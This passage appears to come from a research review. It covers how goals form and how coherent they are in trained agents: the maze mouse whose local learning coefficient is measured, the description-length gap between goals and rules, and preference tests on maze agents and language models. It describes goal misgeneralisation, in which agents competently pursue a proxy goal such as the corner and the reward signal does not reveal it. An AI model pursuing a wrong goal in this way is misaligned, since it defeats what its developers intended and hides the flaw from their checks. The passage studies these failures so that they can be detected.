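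- The discount rate, γ, makes later rewards worth less. Cheese reached on step T counts for γ^(T−1), so with γ = 0.98, cheese ten steps away is worth 0.83.
- The mixing parameter, α, is the share of training episodes in which the cheese appears on a random square. In the other episodes it is always in the top left corner.

Each training step used 9,600 copies of the grid in parallel, and a run lasted about 8,100 steps. With so few situations, Elliott and colleagues could calculate each checkpoint's regret exactly. Regret is how much less reward the network's policy earns on average than the best possible policy would.

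### Three stages

The untrained network moves at random in all four directions. It soon leaves that behaviour, and with intermediate values of α it then typically goes through three stages:

1. **Drift.** The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is and wherever the cheese is.
2. **Corner.** The mouse takes a shortest route to the top left corner. If the cheese lies on such a route, it goes through the cheese.
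3. **Cheese.** The mouse takes a shortest route to the cheese.

Regret stays roughly constant within a stage and drops quickly between stages. To date the changes automatically, Elliott and colleagues treated a policy as a list of four probabilities for each situation. They counted a checkpoint as belonging to a stage if the distance between its list and one that fits the stage's description was at most 15% of the greatest possible distance. Lowering this cut-off to about 8% changed the measured time between the drift and corner stages by up to 43%.

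The settings strongly affect which stages appear. With α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner, and the mouse learns to go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere during testing. With α = 1, nothing distinguishes the corner from other squares, and neither the drift stage nor the corner stage appears. In runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the mouse went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese.

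Elliott and colleagues also fitted a formula to the number of training steps before the corner stage:

steps = −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1h, where h = 1 / (1 − γ).

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. The formula was accurate to within about 9% on the runs used to fit it. It predicts a longer drift stage when α is larger, although Elliott and colleagues argue that a larger α gives the network more incentive to leave that stage.

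### Capable behaviour, wrong goal

The corner-stage mouse navigates well, but to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new situations a policy keeps its abilities but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied the problem in a version of this environment with walls inside the grid. They call "go to the corner" a proxy goal because it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some others.

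Their first theorem explains why ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes distinguish the two goals. A mouse that always seeks the corner gets the best possible reward in the other mazes, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within a small amount ε of the best possible average, it can produce the corner-seeking policy when α is no larger than ε.

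In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, networks trained in the standard way sought the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. They also checked that these networks reached the corner in the test mazes, since a mouse could also miss the cheese through incompetence, by getting lost. In a second environment, where the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, putting the cheese elsewhere in about 1% of training cases was enough to prevent the problem.

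They then tried training methods that search for mazes where the network has high regret and use those mazes more often. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret exactly when the cheese is not in the corner, so such mazes become more common in training. With these methods, 1% was enough in the corner environment as well.

With α = 0.6, by contrast, the wrong goal is only temporary. But Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping their example run at step 2,000 would have produced a mouse that seeks the corner.

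### The local learning coefficient

Elliott and colleagues measured the network's complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it by how precisely the weights have to be set.

Suppose that someone changes a trained network's weights slightly. Some of the resulting networks do almost as well as the original. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss, or here regret, is at most ε higher. As ε gets small, this volume typically shrinks as

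V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a point inside it.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two weights, w₁ and w₂. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. In the second case, the weights can change in many more ways without raising the loss much.

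If all d weights mattered independently, λ would be d/2. The mouse's network has about 200,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, so λ would be about 100,000. The estimates were in the tens and hundreds, because most changes to a neural network's weights make little difference or can be offset by other changes.

Nobody can calculate the LLC of such a network exactly. The estimate comes from sampling networks near the checkpoint:

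1. Start from the saved weights and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards their starting point.
2. Average the regret of the networks along the way, and subtract the regret of the checkpoint.
3. Multiply the difference by a constant, which Elliott and colleagues set to 1,000.

They averaged 25 training runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, settings chosen because the most runs went through both transitions:

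| Stage | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The LLC rose quickly at each transition, just as regret fell, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They also tested whether the LLC was just a linear function of regret. A linear function would rise by the same amount per unit fall in regret at both transitions, but the LLC did not in the 23 runs with all three stages (p ≈ 0.0001). The overall size of the weights grew steadily rather than in steps, from about 70 to 77.

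The exact values are less reliable than their order. Divided by the constant of 1,000, an LLC of 328.7 corresponds to an average increase in regret of 0.33. Total reward cannot exceed 1, so this is a large drop in performance, but the LLC is defined in terms of very small drops. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) warn in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

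The estimates also take a lot of compute. They took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint, while an entire training run took roughly three. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a related measure of volume that needs far fewer samples.

### A code for the weights

The LLC is directly linked to the description length of a network's weights. Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a two-part code which first states a setting of the weights and then uses it to encode n training examples. This code is about λ log n longer than one based on the true source of the data. It has the same form as L(H) + L(D | H), but the hypothesis H is the network itself rather than a rule or goal for its behaviour.

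They tested the connection on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of distinct values each weight needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98), so networks with a higher LLC were harder to compress.

### Why the simpler policy comes first

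Elliott and colleagues explain the order of the stages with an idealised learner. It starts with some probability for every setting of the weights and lowers the probability of those with high regret as it sees more episodes. The total probability it gives to a region depends on how well the best network there does, and on how many of that network's neighbours do nearly as well. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of that total, before normalising. After n episodes it is approximately

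F = nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret of the best network in the region and λ is its LLC. The learner favours the region with the lowest F.

Let δG be the amount by which the corner policy's regret exceeds the cheese policy's, and let δλ be the amount by which the cheese policy's LLC exceeds the corner policy's. The difference in free energy is then

F(corner) − F(cheese) = n δG − δλ log n.

For small n the second term can be larger, so the learner favours the corner. As n grows, n δG eventually overtakes it. The switch comes at n*, where

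n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

The formula has the same structure as the one Wurgaft and colleagues used for in-context learning. Both balance evidence from the data against a preference for simplicity.

We can try the formula on this mouse using the measured LLCs. A corner-stage mouse moves only up and left, so it reaches cheese on a random square in 7 out of 24 cases. From this, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, we calculate that δG is about 0.37. The difference in LLC is 202.5, so n* is about 4,600 episodes.

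A single training step uses 9,600 episodes. The example run was still in the corner stage after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million episodes, so the formula's prediction is thousands of times too early. The idealised learner compares all settings of the weights at once, while real training moves between them by small changes. Elliott and colleagues say the relationship between the two is an open problem, and they use the theory only to predict that regret should fall in steps, with the LLC rising at each drop. Even for the idealised learner, the formula needs an extra condition at any stage that isn't optimal.

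The formula helps explain the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A mouse that seeks the corner loses reward only when the cheese is elsewhere, so δG is proportional to α. If α falls from 60% to 1% and the LLCs stay the same, n* rises from about 4,600 to about 420,000. A simple wrong goal can therefore last longer when the mazes that distinguish the goals are rarer.

### Scoring the drift stage

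The calculations below are our own. They use idealised versions of the three stages, with the mouse and cheese placed uniformly at random. When two moves are equally good, the mouse picks each half the time.

A deterministic policy table needs two bits for each of the 14,520 situations, or 29,040 bits. Comparing goals with rules is easier without the 120 situations where the mouse is already in the corner and has nowhere to go. That leaves 14,400 situations, with 120 possible squares for the mouse.

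In the drift stage, the rule "up or left with equal probability" takes exactly 1 bit per action. The goal "reach the corner" makes almost the same predictions, because up and left are equally good on 100 of the 120 squares. But on the other 20, along the top and left edges, only one move is best, and the mouse pushes into the wall half the time. These pushes are 10 of every 120 moves, so the best-fitting constant error rate is 1/12.

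With that error rate, the goal-based description has these costs:

- Away from the edges, each of the two best moves has a probability of 11/24 and takes 1.13 bits.
- On an edge, the one best move has a probability of 11/12 and takes 0.13 bits.
- A push into the wall is one of three possible mistakes, so it has a probability of 1/36 and takes 5.17 bits.

The average is (100 × 1.13 + 20 × 2.65) / 120, or about 1.38 bits per action. The constant rule is therefore shorter.

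This result doesn't depend much on the model of mistakes. Pushing into a wall wastes one step, while moving away from the corner wastes two. If the probability of a mistake falls with the number of steps it wastes, the best fit takes about 1.13 bits per action, which is still more than 1.

Comparing the goal with the table gives the opposite result. The table takes 2 bits per action, which is 0.62 more than the goal takes, or about 8,900 bits more over the 14,400 situations. Anyone who compared the goal only with a table would conclude that a goal already described the behaviour better, although the mouse's moves don't depend on anything it sees.

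### Scoring the corner and cheese stages

A mouse might instead always follow a shortest route to the corner and ignore the cheese. Each move takes 1 bit to describe away from the edges, where the mouse still chooses between two good moves, and 0 bits on an edge, where its move is certain. The goal-based description therefore averages 100/120, or 0.83 bits per action, while the constant rule still takes 1 bit.

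Naming one of 121 squares as the goal takes about 7 bits. At 1/6 of a bit per action, the total saving reaches 7 bits after about 42 actions. If the route-finder takes another 200 bits, as in the earlier maze, the saving takes about 1,240 actions to cover both.

But a better rule is "go up or left at random, but never into a wall." It makes the same predictions as the goal in every situation, so it also takes 0.83 bits per action, and no amount of data will distinguish the two.

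The real corner stage is slightly more complicated, because the mouse goes through the cheese when it can. In 1,100 of the 14,400 situations, the mouse is away from the edges and directly below or directly to the right of the cheese, so its move is certain. Adding a preference for routes through the cheese lowers the number of bits the goal needs to 0.76 per action. A rule that uses the direction of the cheese as well as the walls also needs 0.76.

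In the cheese stage, the mouse has two equally good moves unless it is in the same row or column as the cheese. The goal "reach the cheese" again takes 0.83 bits per action, as does a rule based only on the cheese's relative position, such as "if the cheese is above and to the right, go up or right." There are eight such directions, and listing the allowed moves for each takes about 31 bits. On an open grid, any move toward the cheese's row or column starts a shortest route, so a route-finder would add nothing to this rule.

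This table shows the gap at each stage for different sets of rival rules. The gap counts only the bits for recording the moves, and a positive gap favours the goal.

| Best direct map allowed | Drift | Corner, ignoring cheese | Corner, through cheese | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy table | +0.62 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.17 |
| Constant rule | −0.38 | +0.17 | +0.24 | +1.17 |
| Rule that uses nearby walls | −0.38 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.99 |
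| Rule that uses walls and the cheese's direction | −0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on which rule the goal is compared with, and a table is easy to beat. Against a table, the crossover comes before the drift stage. Against a constant rule, it comes between the drift and corner stages. Against a rule that uses both walls and the cheese's direction, the goal never describes the moves better, and the sign of the gap depends on the few dozen or few hundred bits needed to state the rule, the goal and the route-finder.

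Comparing one goal with another gives a much clearer result. For a mouse in the corner stage that goes through the cheese when it can, "reach the cheese" takes 1.96 bits per action, hardly better than guessing, while "reach the corner" takes 0.83. Once the mouse seeks the cheese, "reach the corner" takes 2.02, worse than guessing. A developer who scored both goals on random placements would notice the misgeneralisation immediately, even while goals and rules were tied. If every test had the cheese in the corner, the two goals would predict the same moves and the developer would miss the mistake.

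All of these figures assume the mouse splits ties evenly, but a real network may not. Elliott and colleagues count a policy as belonging to the corner stage whatever mixture of up and left it uses away from the edges. Suppose the mouse always goes up until it meets the wall and then goes left. A rule describing this predicts every move using zero bits per action. The goal-based description, if it still splits ties evenly, needs 0.83 bits per action, or 12,000 bits more than the rule over the 14,400 situations. Adding "when in doubt, go up" to the goal-based description makes the two score equally again. Without an addition like this, a network could look less goal-directed simply because it became more consistent.

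### Why walls inside the grid could break the tie

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes of 13 by 13 squares, in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The best move can depend on the whole layout. If the cheese is two squares to the left of the mouse with a wall in between, the mouse has to go round, and which way is shorter may depend on a wall several squares away.

Two such mazes can look the same close to the mouse and have the cheese in the same direction, even though the only good move is up in one and down in the other. A rule that uses only the nearby walls and the cheese's direction has to give the same probabilities in both mazes. If the mazes are equally common, its best prediction is one half for each move, which takes 1 bit. A goal combined with a route-finder predicts the move in both mazes, which takes 0 bits.

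Every decision of this kind adds at least 1 bit to the gap, so about 200 of them would offset a 200-bit route-finder. A rule could close the gap by taking more of the map into account, but to be right every time it would need to contain a route-finder too. The two descriptions would then tie again, for the reason that Orseau and colleagues gave. So internal walls can break the tie only with rules that don't plan.

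The size of the gap would depend on how often a mouse meets these decisions. With few walls, "move towards the cheese, and go round anything in the way" might be right nearly every time. Elliott and colleagues suggest adding internal walls to their own environment, though their aim is to see whether the LLC can detect changes in how a network behaves in situations it hasn't trained on.

### Easier to describe, harder to build

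Between the drift and cheese stages, the best goal-based description of the mouse's moves shortened from 1.38 to 0.83 bits per action, while the LLC rose more than elevenfold. Behaviour can therefore become easier to describe by a goal while the network producing it becomes more complex.

The two measures make different assumptions about what is already known. "Go to the cheese" is a short description for a reader who has the map, knows where the mouse and the cheese are, and can find a route. The network has to use its weights to locate the mouse and the cheese in a grid of 0s and 1s and compare their positions before it can choose a move. To make the mouse drift, the network can ignore its input and always give the same output.

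DeMoss and colleagues found the opposite in grokking, where the complexity of the weights fell as the network generalised, replacing a memorised list with a rule. The mouse's network had no memorised list to replace, and each new stage required it to use more of what it saw.

The LLC can also change when the behaviour doesn't. In every run it gradually declined late in the cheese stage, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training finding a simpler way to represent the same policy. The description gap depends only on the agent's moves, so it would stay flat during that decline.

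They also estimated the LLC using only situations with the cheese in the corner, where seeking the corner and seeking the cheese lead to the same behaviour. The estimate still often jumped at the transition between those two stages. These estimates were much noisier than the main ones, but they suggest that the LLC can sometimes reveal a change of policy in tests where the mouse's behaviour does not.

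## What makes a goal coherent, and how to test it

A goal can describe the mouse's behaviour in three ways, which differ in how much they reveal about new situations:

- "Go to the cheese" predicts the mouse's moves on one run through one maze.
- "Go to the cheese" predicts its moves from every starting square, wherever the cheese is.
- The mouse has a stable ranking of things it might go to, such as cheese, water and nuts, and the ranking predicts its choice between two things it has never seen together.

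Orseau and colleagues scored goals on single paths, and Elliott and colleagues' calculations for the mouse covered many situations but only one goal at a time. A ranking of goals matters to developers because new situations often force a system to choose between things it learned to pursue separately. A system is coherent to the degree that one fixed set of preferences predicts its choices across many situations, including situations that weren't used to infer those preferences.

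### Turning choices into scores

The basic requirement for a ranking is transitivity. A mouse that prefers cheese to water and water to nuts must also prefer cheese to nuts. If it prefers nuts to cheese, its preferences form a cycle, and no assignment of numbers gives the preferred item the higher number in all three pairs. If the preferences cover every pair and contain no cycles, such numbers exist and form a utility function.

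A ranking is also a short description of the preferences. With 24 objects there are 276 pairs, so recording the preferred object in each pair takes 276 bits. A ranking of the 24 objects takes only about 79 bits and determines the preference in every pair. With three objects, six of the eight possible patterns of preference are transitive, so passing a transitivity test would be very weak evidence of a coherent goal.

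Real choices vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers need a version of transitivity that allows for mistakes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a lenient version, in which the system must follow a single fixed order at least half the time in every pair of options, and a strict version, in which it must do so at least 90% of the time.

The Boltzmann choice model gives exact probabilities. Each item has a score s, and the probability of choosing A over B is

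P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Two options with equal scores are each chosen 50% of the time, and the odds of choosing the higher-scoring option grow exponentially with the difference in scores, so odds multiply along a chain of preferences. Suppose a mouse chooses cheese over water three times out of four, which is odds of 3 to 1, and water over nuts at the same odds. Under the Boltzmann model, it must then choose cheese over nuts at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A mouse that does so only 76% of the time still has a transitive ranking, but it doesn't fit the model.

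### Predicting choices left out of the fit

Only differences between scores matter, so scoring 24 objects takes 23 adjustable numbers. That is far fewer than the 276 pairs, but still enough to fit some chance patterns in the data. The usual safeguard is to fit the scores to some of the pairs and use those scores to predict the rest. A utility function that merely lists the recorded choices fails this test because it makes no predictions for other pairs.

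If repeats of the same question appear in both the fitting data and the test data, remembering the answers is enough to pass the test. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models prefer more of a good thing to less of it, avoids this by keeping all the repeats of a comparison in either the fitting data or the test data.

Coherence and the description gap have to be measured separately, because passing a held-out test doesn't show that a goal describes an agent's behaviour better than a rule does. For example, an agent that always goes to the redder of two objects has a perfectly transitive ranking, but "go to the redder one" is a very short rule.

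### Maze agents trained on one or two goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a held-out test on agents that had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. Each agent is a network with 4.8 million weights that takes an image of an 8 by 8 maze as input. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, such as a red cross or a black ring, and loses 0.1 on every other step. An episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

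The training goals combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents each learned one of these goals over 3 million steps. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained under similar one- and two-stage schedules that included an unrewarded distractor object in at least some mazes.

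For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes to make 24 objects. They put each agent in 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training did not determine what the agents should do in most of these tests, so their choices could have been erratic.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, repeating this until they had tested every pair. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates of reaching the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points. The predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average.

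The goals that best described these agents often differed from the ones their designers had rewarded. An agent trained to find red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of any shape. An agent trained to find red diamonds instead strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. In general, shape mattered more than colour, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least.

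Early goals also persisted. An agent trained to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, although neither had brought any reward for 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

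An agent's reward would not have revealed any of this. In many runs, reward dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. In some, it didn't drop at all, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

Brown and Young measured preferences only at the end of training. Each two-stage agent began as a copy of a one-stage agent, so they have measurements from before and after the second stage, but none from during either stage. They also trained each agent only once, so they could not directly measure how much the preferences depend on chance.

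The same test could be run on checkpoints, but at 100 mazes per pair, each checkpoint would need 27,600 episodes of up to 200 steps. That is as many as 5.5 million steps, compared with 3 million for a whole training stage. Directional accuracy would also be a poor measure early in training. If an agent wandered at random and was equally likely to reach either object, about a third of its pairs would still differ by ten percentage points or more by chance over 100 episodes, and no set of scores could predict the direction of those differences. Accuracy would therefore start near 50% and rise as the agent became more decisive, even if its preferences had never contained a cycle. Comparing the held-out code length of the scores with that of blind guessing, and with that of the best possible code for each pair, would distinguish indifference from contradictory preferences.

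### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences without testing the agent at all. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's millions of weights with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. If φ lists an object's features, the object's value is

v = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. The predicted probability that the agent reaches its goal, when the alternative is to reach nothing, is e^v / (1 + e^v).

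The method then simulates training on these ten numbers. It adjusts w in small steps to make reaching the goal more likely, with a bonus of size τ for acting randomly, which keeps the probability below 100%. Without distractors, the adjustments stop when the goal's value is 1/τ. If w₀ is the starting point, the result is approximately

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of its final value, and the formula divides that shortfall among the goal's features. A later stage starts from the numbers the earlier stage produced.

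A simplified version shows why early goals persist. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, they don't affect each other, and a goal's final value is 1. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamonds 0.5 each. Red crosses are already worth 0.5 because they are red, so training on them only has to add another 0.5, divided equally between red and crosses.

| Training sequence | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
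|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These invented numbers reproduce the main patterns in the real agents. Diamonds keep their value through later training on crosses, the shared colour gains value, and the new shape gains less than it would have on its own. The order of training matters only when the goals share a feature, as Brown and Young also found. They note that a classic model of how animals learn associations makes similar predictions.

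The fitted version of S also accounts for the difference between crosses and diamonds. We calculate from its published values that training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red, while training on a red diamond raises the value of red about a quarter more than the value of diamonds.

The model has 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share. The table gives its average error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, in predicting whether an agent reaches one object, the other or neither.

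| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices gives an error of 0.092, the lowest that any Boltzmann model can reach. Latent policy gradients achieve about 79% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. Using only the last stage is clearly worse, so the earlier stage matters. But ignoring the order increases the error only slightly, so the order effects are real but small on average.

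This study is a first test of a research agenda that Brown and Young call Developmental Cognitive Interpretability. The idea is to explain an AI system's behaviour through things like goals and preferences, and to model how training changes them. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure.
2. A few interpretable quantities, such as preference scores, can capture that structure.
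3. Information about training is enough to predict how those quantities change.
4. Predictions learned from some systems carry over to similar systems with different training, and to new situations.

The maze results support all four assumptions in a very simple setting. For language models, Brown and Young think there is evidence for structured behaviour and for preference scores, but nobody has directly shown that training information predicts how the scores develop. Researchers would measure the description gap again at every checkpoint, so it depends only on behaviour having structure that a goal can capture. If the other two assumptions also held for large models, developers could forecast a system's preferences before training it.

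### Preferences in language models

A language model can answer questions about its preferences directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, so the result for each pair is a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

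They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the Boltzmann model, except that some outcomes can have more variable utilities than others. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm chose the most informative ones to ask about.

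Mazeika and colleagues compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores had stronger preferences, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triads of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

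Larger models may be less prone to always answering "A", which could explain part of this trend. Averaging over both orders turns that habit into a 50% preference, which looks like indifference. A model with less of the habit will therefore appear to have stronger and more consistent preferences, even if the preferences themselves haven't changed.

Later studies have questioned whether a single ranking is the right description. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of transitivity for every combination of model and data set it tested, more than any single ranking with random noise could explain. For example, when asked whom to sacrifice in an accident, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. This is compatible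 with the low rate of cycles found by Mazeika and colleagues, because one ranking can predict most choices and still be detectably wrong. Allowing only one set of preferences can hide a more accurate description, as with the triangle that changed direction in the grid world.

A different objection is that stated preferences may not affect what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the preference test on seven models, using outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, as if for a competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others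 low.

A panel of other language models compared the results without seeing the promises. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Adding an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, which shows that the models could have done better. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, so they also responded to some consequences. The ranking predicted nearly every held-out choice between outcomes, but it didn't predict how hard the models worked for those outcomes. A held-out test shows that preferences carry over to new questions of the same kind, and a developer needs other tests for different kinds of behaviour.

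*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes the preferences a model states from those it reveals by choosing between tasks. It cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that compared the two and found only moderate coherence.

### Errors that follow no goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence through mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They split the error into two parts,

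error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error of the model's average answer and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence. A mouse that always goes to the corner instead of the cheese has an error-incoherence of 0. It would be close to 1 for a mouse that usually finds the cheese but occasionally gets lost, in a different place each time.

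They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because longer reasoning goes with harder questions. But even on the same question, attempts that ran longer than usual were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as likely to be correct.

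Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors were less consistent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Something like this happened when Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster as size increased. The networks seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it through a long series of steps.

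Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because most of their tasks had a known right answer, and they didn't think the training objectives for those tasks were badly specified. They acknowledge that if a training objective is wrong, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Also, nobody can calculate bias for an unknown goal, because there is no correct answer to compare with.

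Their results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model can have consistent preferences when it answers with a single letter and still behave erratically over hundreds of steps, because small variations add up unless something corrects them. Unpredictable mistakes lengthen the goal-based description, so a goal may describe the model's behaviour better in short tests than over long tasks.

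### From model size to training time

Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes, each at the end of its own training, so their comparison can't show when coherence appears during a single run. If a model's fitted utilities predict 80% of its choices at the end of training, that figure may have risen steadily, jumped near the end, or reached 95% and then fallen. Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in their data and in how developers refined them, so size may not be the cause of differences in coherence.

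Research on checkpoints mostly measures something other than coherence. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of four language models through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and another model classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

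Most of the change in the models' opinions came early in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. On immigration, one model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Preference optimisation, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed opinions much less, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of answers that took opposite sides, some methods shifted opinions a lot.

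The study didn't test whether these opinions fit a single ranking, so changes in them don't show whether they became more or less coherent. The timing also can't be calculated during training, because Bhatia and colleagues measure how long an opinion takes to approach its peak, and the peak isn't known until training is over.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring stability. It recorded which answers a model abandoned when a user disagreed, and compared this pattern across 85 checkpoints of that model. Through most of pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, the pattern had a correlation of at most 0.15 with the one at the end of pretraining, and the similarity appeared mainly in the last part of the phase. The patterns were much more stable in post-training, with correlations between neighbouring checkpoints of 0.65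 to 0.99 in two model families. A ranking fitted early in pretraining might therefore be a poor guide to the finished model.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) compared checkpoints with a known goal. It post-trained a small language model to carry out tasks through six software interfaces, and scored every checkpoint on the same set of situations by how far the model's preferences among actions were from the optimal ones. This error fell by 69% to 90% over training, and by just as much on tasks the model hadn't trained on. However, the preferences became specific to the interface used in training, so a test through only one interface would have overstated how widely the goal applied. The study didn't score a rival rule, so it can't show whether the goal was ever the shorter description.

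The nearest thing to a measurement of coherence during training comes from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026). In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, they studied how to give models new beliefs without damaging them, and used the strength of the models' preferences as a sign of damage. They fitted utilities to choices among 500 items and averaged |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other. The result is 0% if every choice is a coin flip and 100% if every preference is certain.

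Nutter and colleagues applied this measure to successive post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-32B, an open model with two finished versions that share pretraining. The version trained to follow instructions scored 61.3% and the version trained to reason at length scored 33.2%. The researchers suspect that the second version's chat format distorted some of their other tests, so part of this difference may be an artefact. A low score is also ambiguous, because both indifference and contradictory choices push the fitted probabilities towards 50%.

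Their clearest result is that further training can weaken preferences. When they trained a finished 14-billion-weight model on invented documents, its score fell from 65.3% to 33.4%, which means the average fitted probability of the preferred item fell from about 83% to 67%. A 70-billion-weight model's score fell from 84.8% to 41.6%. Both scores fell less when they trained the pretrained model on the documents instead and added the resulting weight change to the finished model. So a model that passes a coherence test at one checkpoint may fail the same test later.

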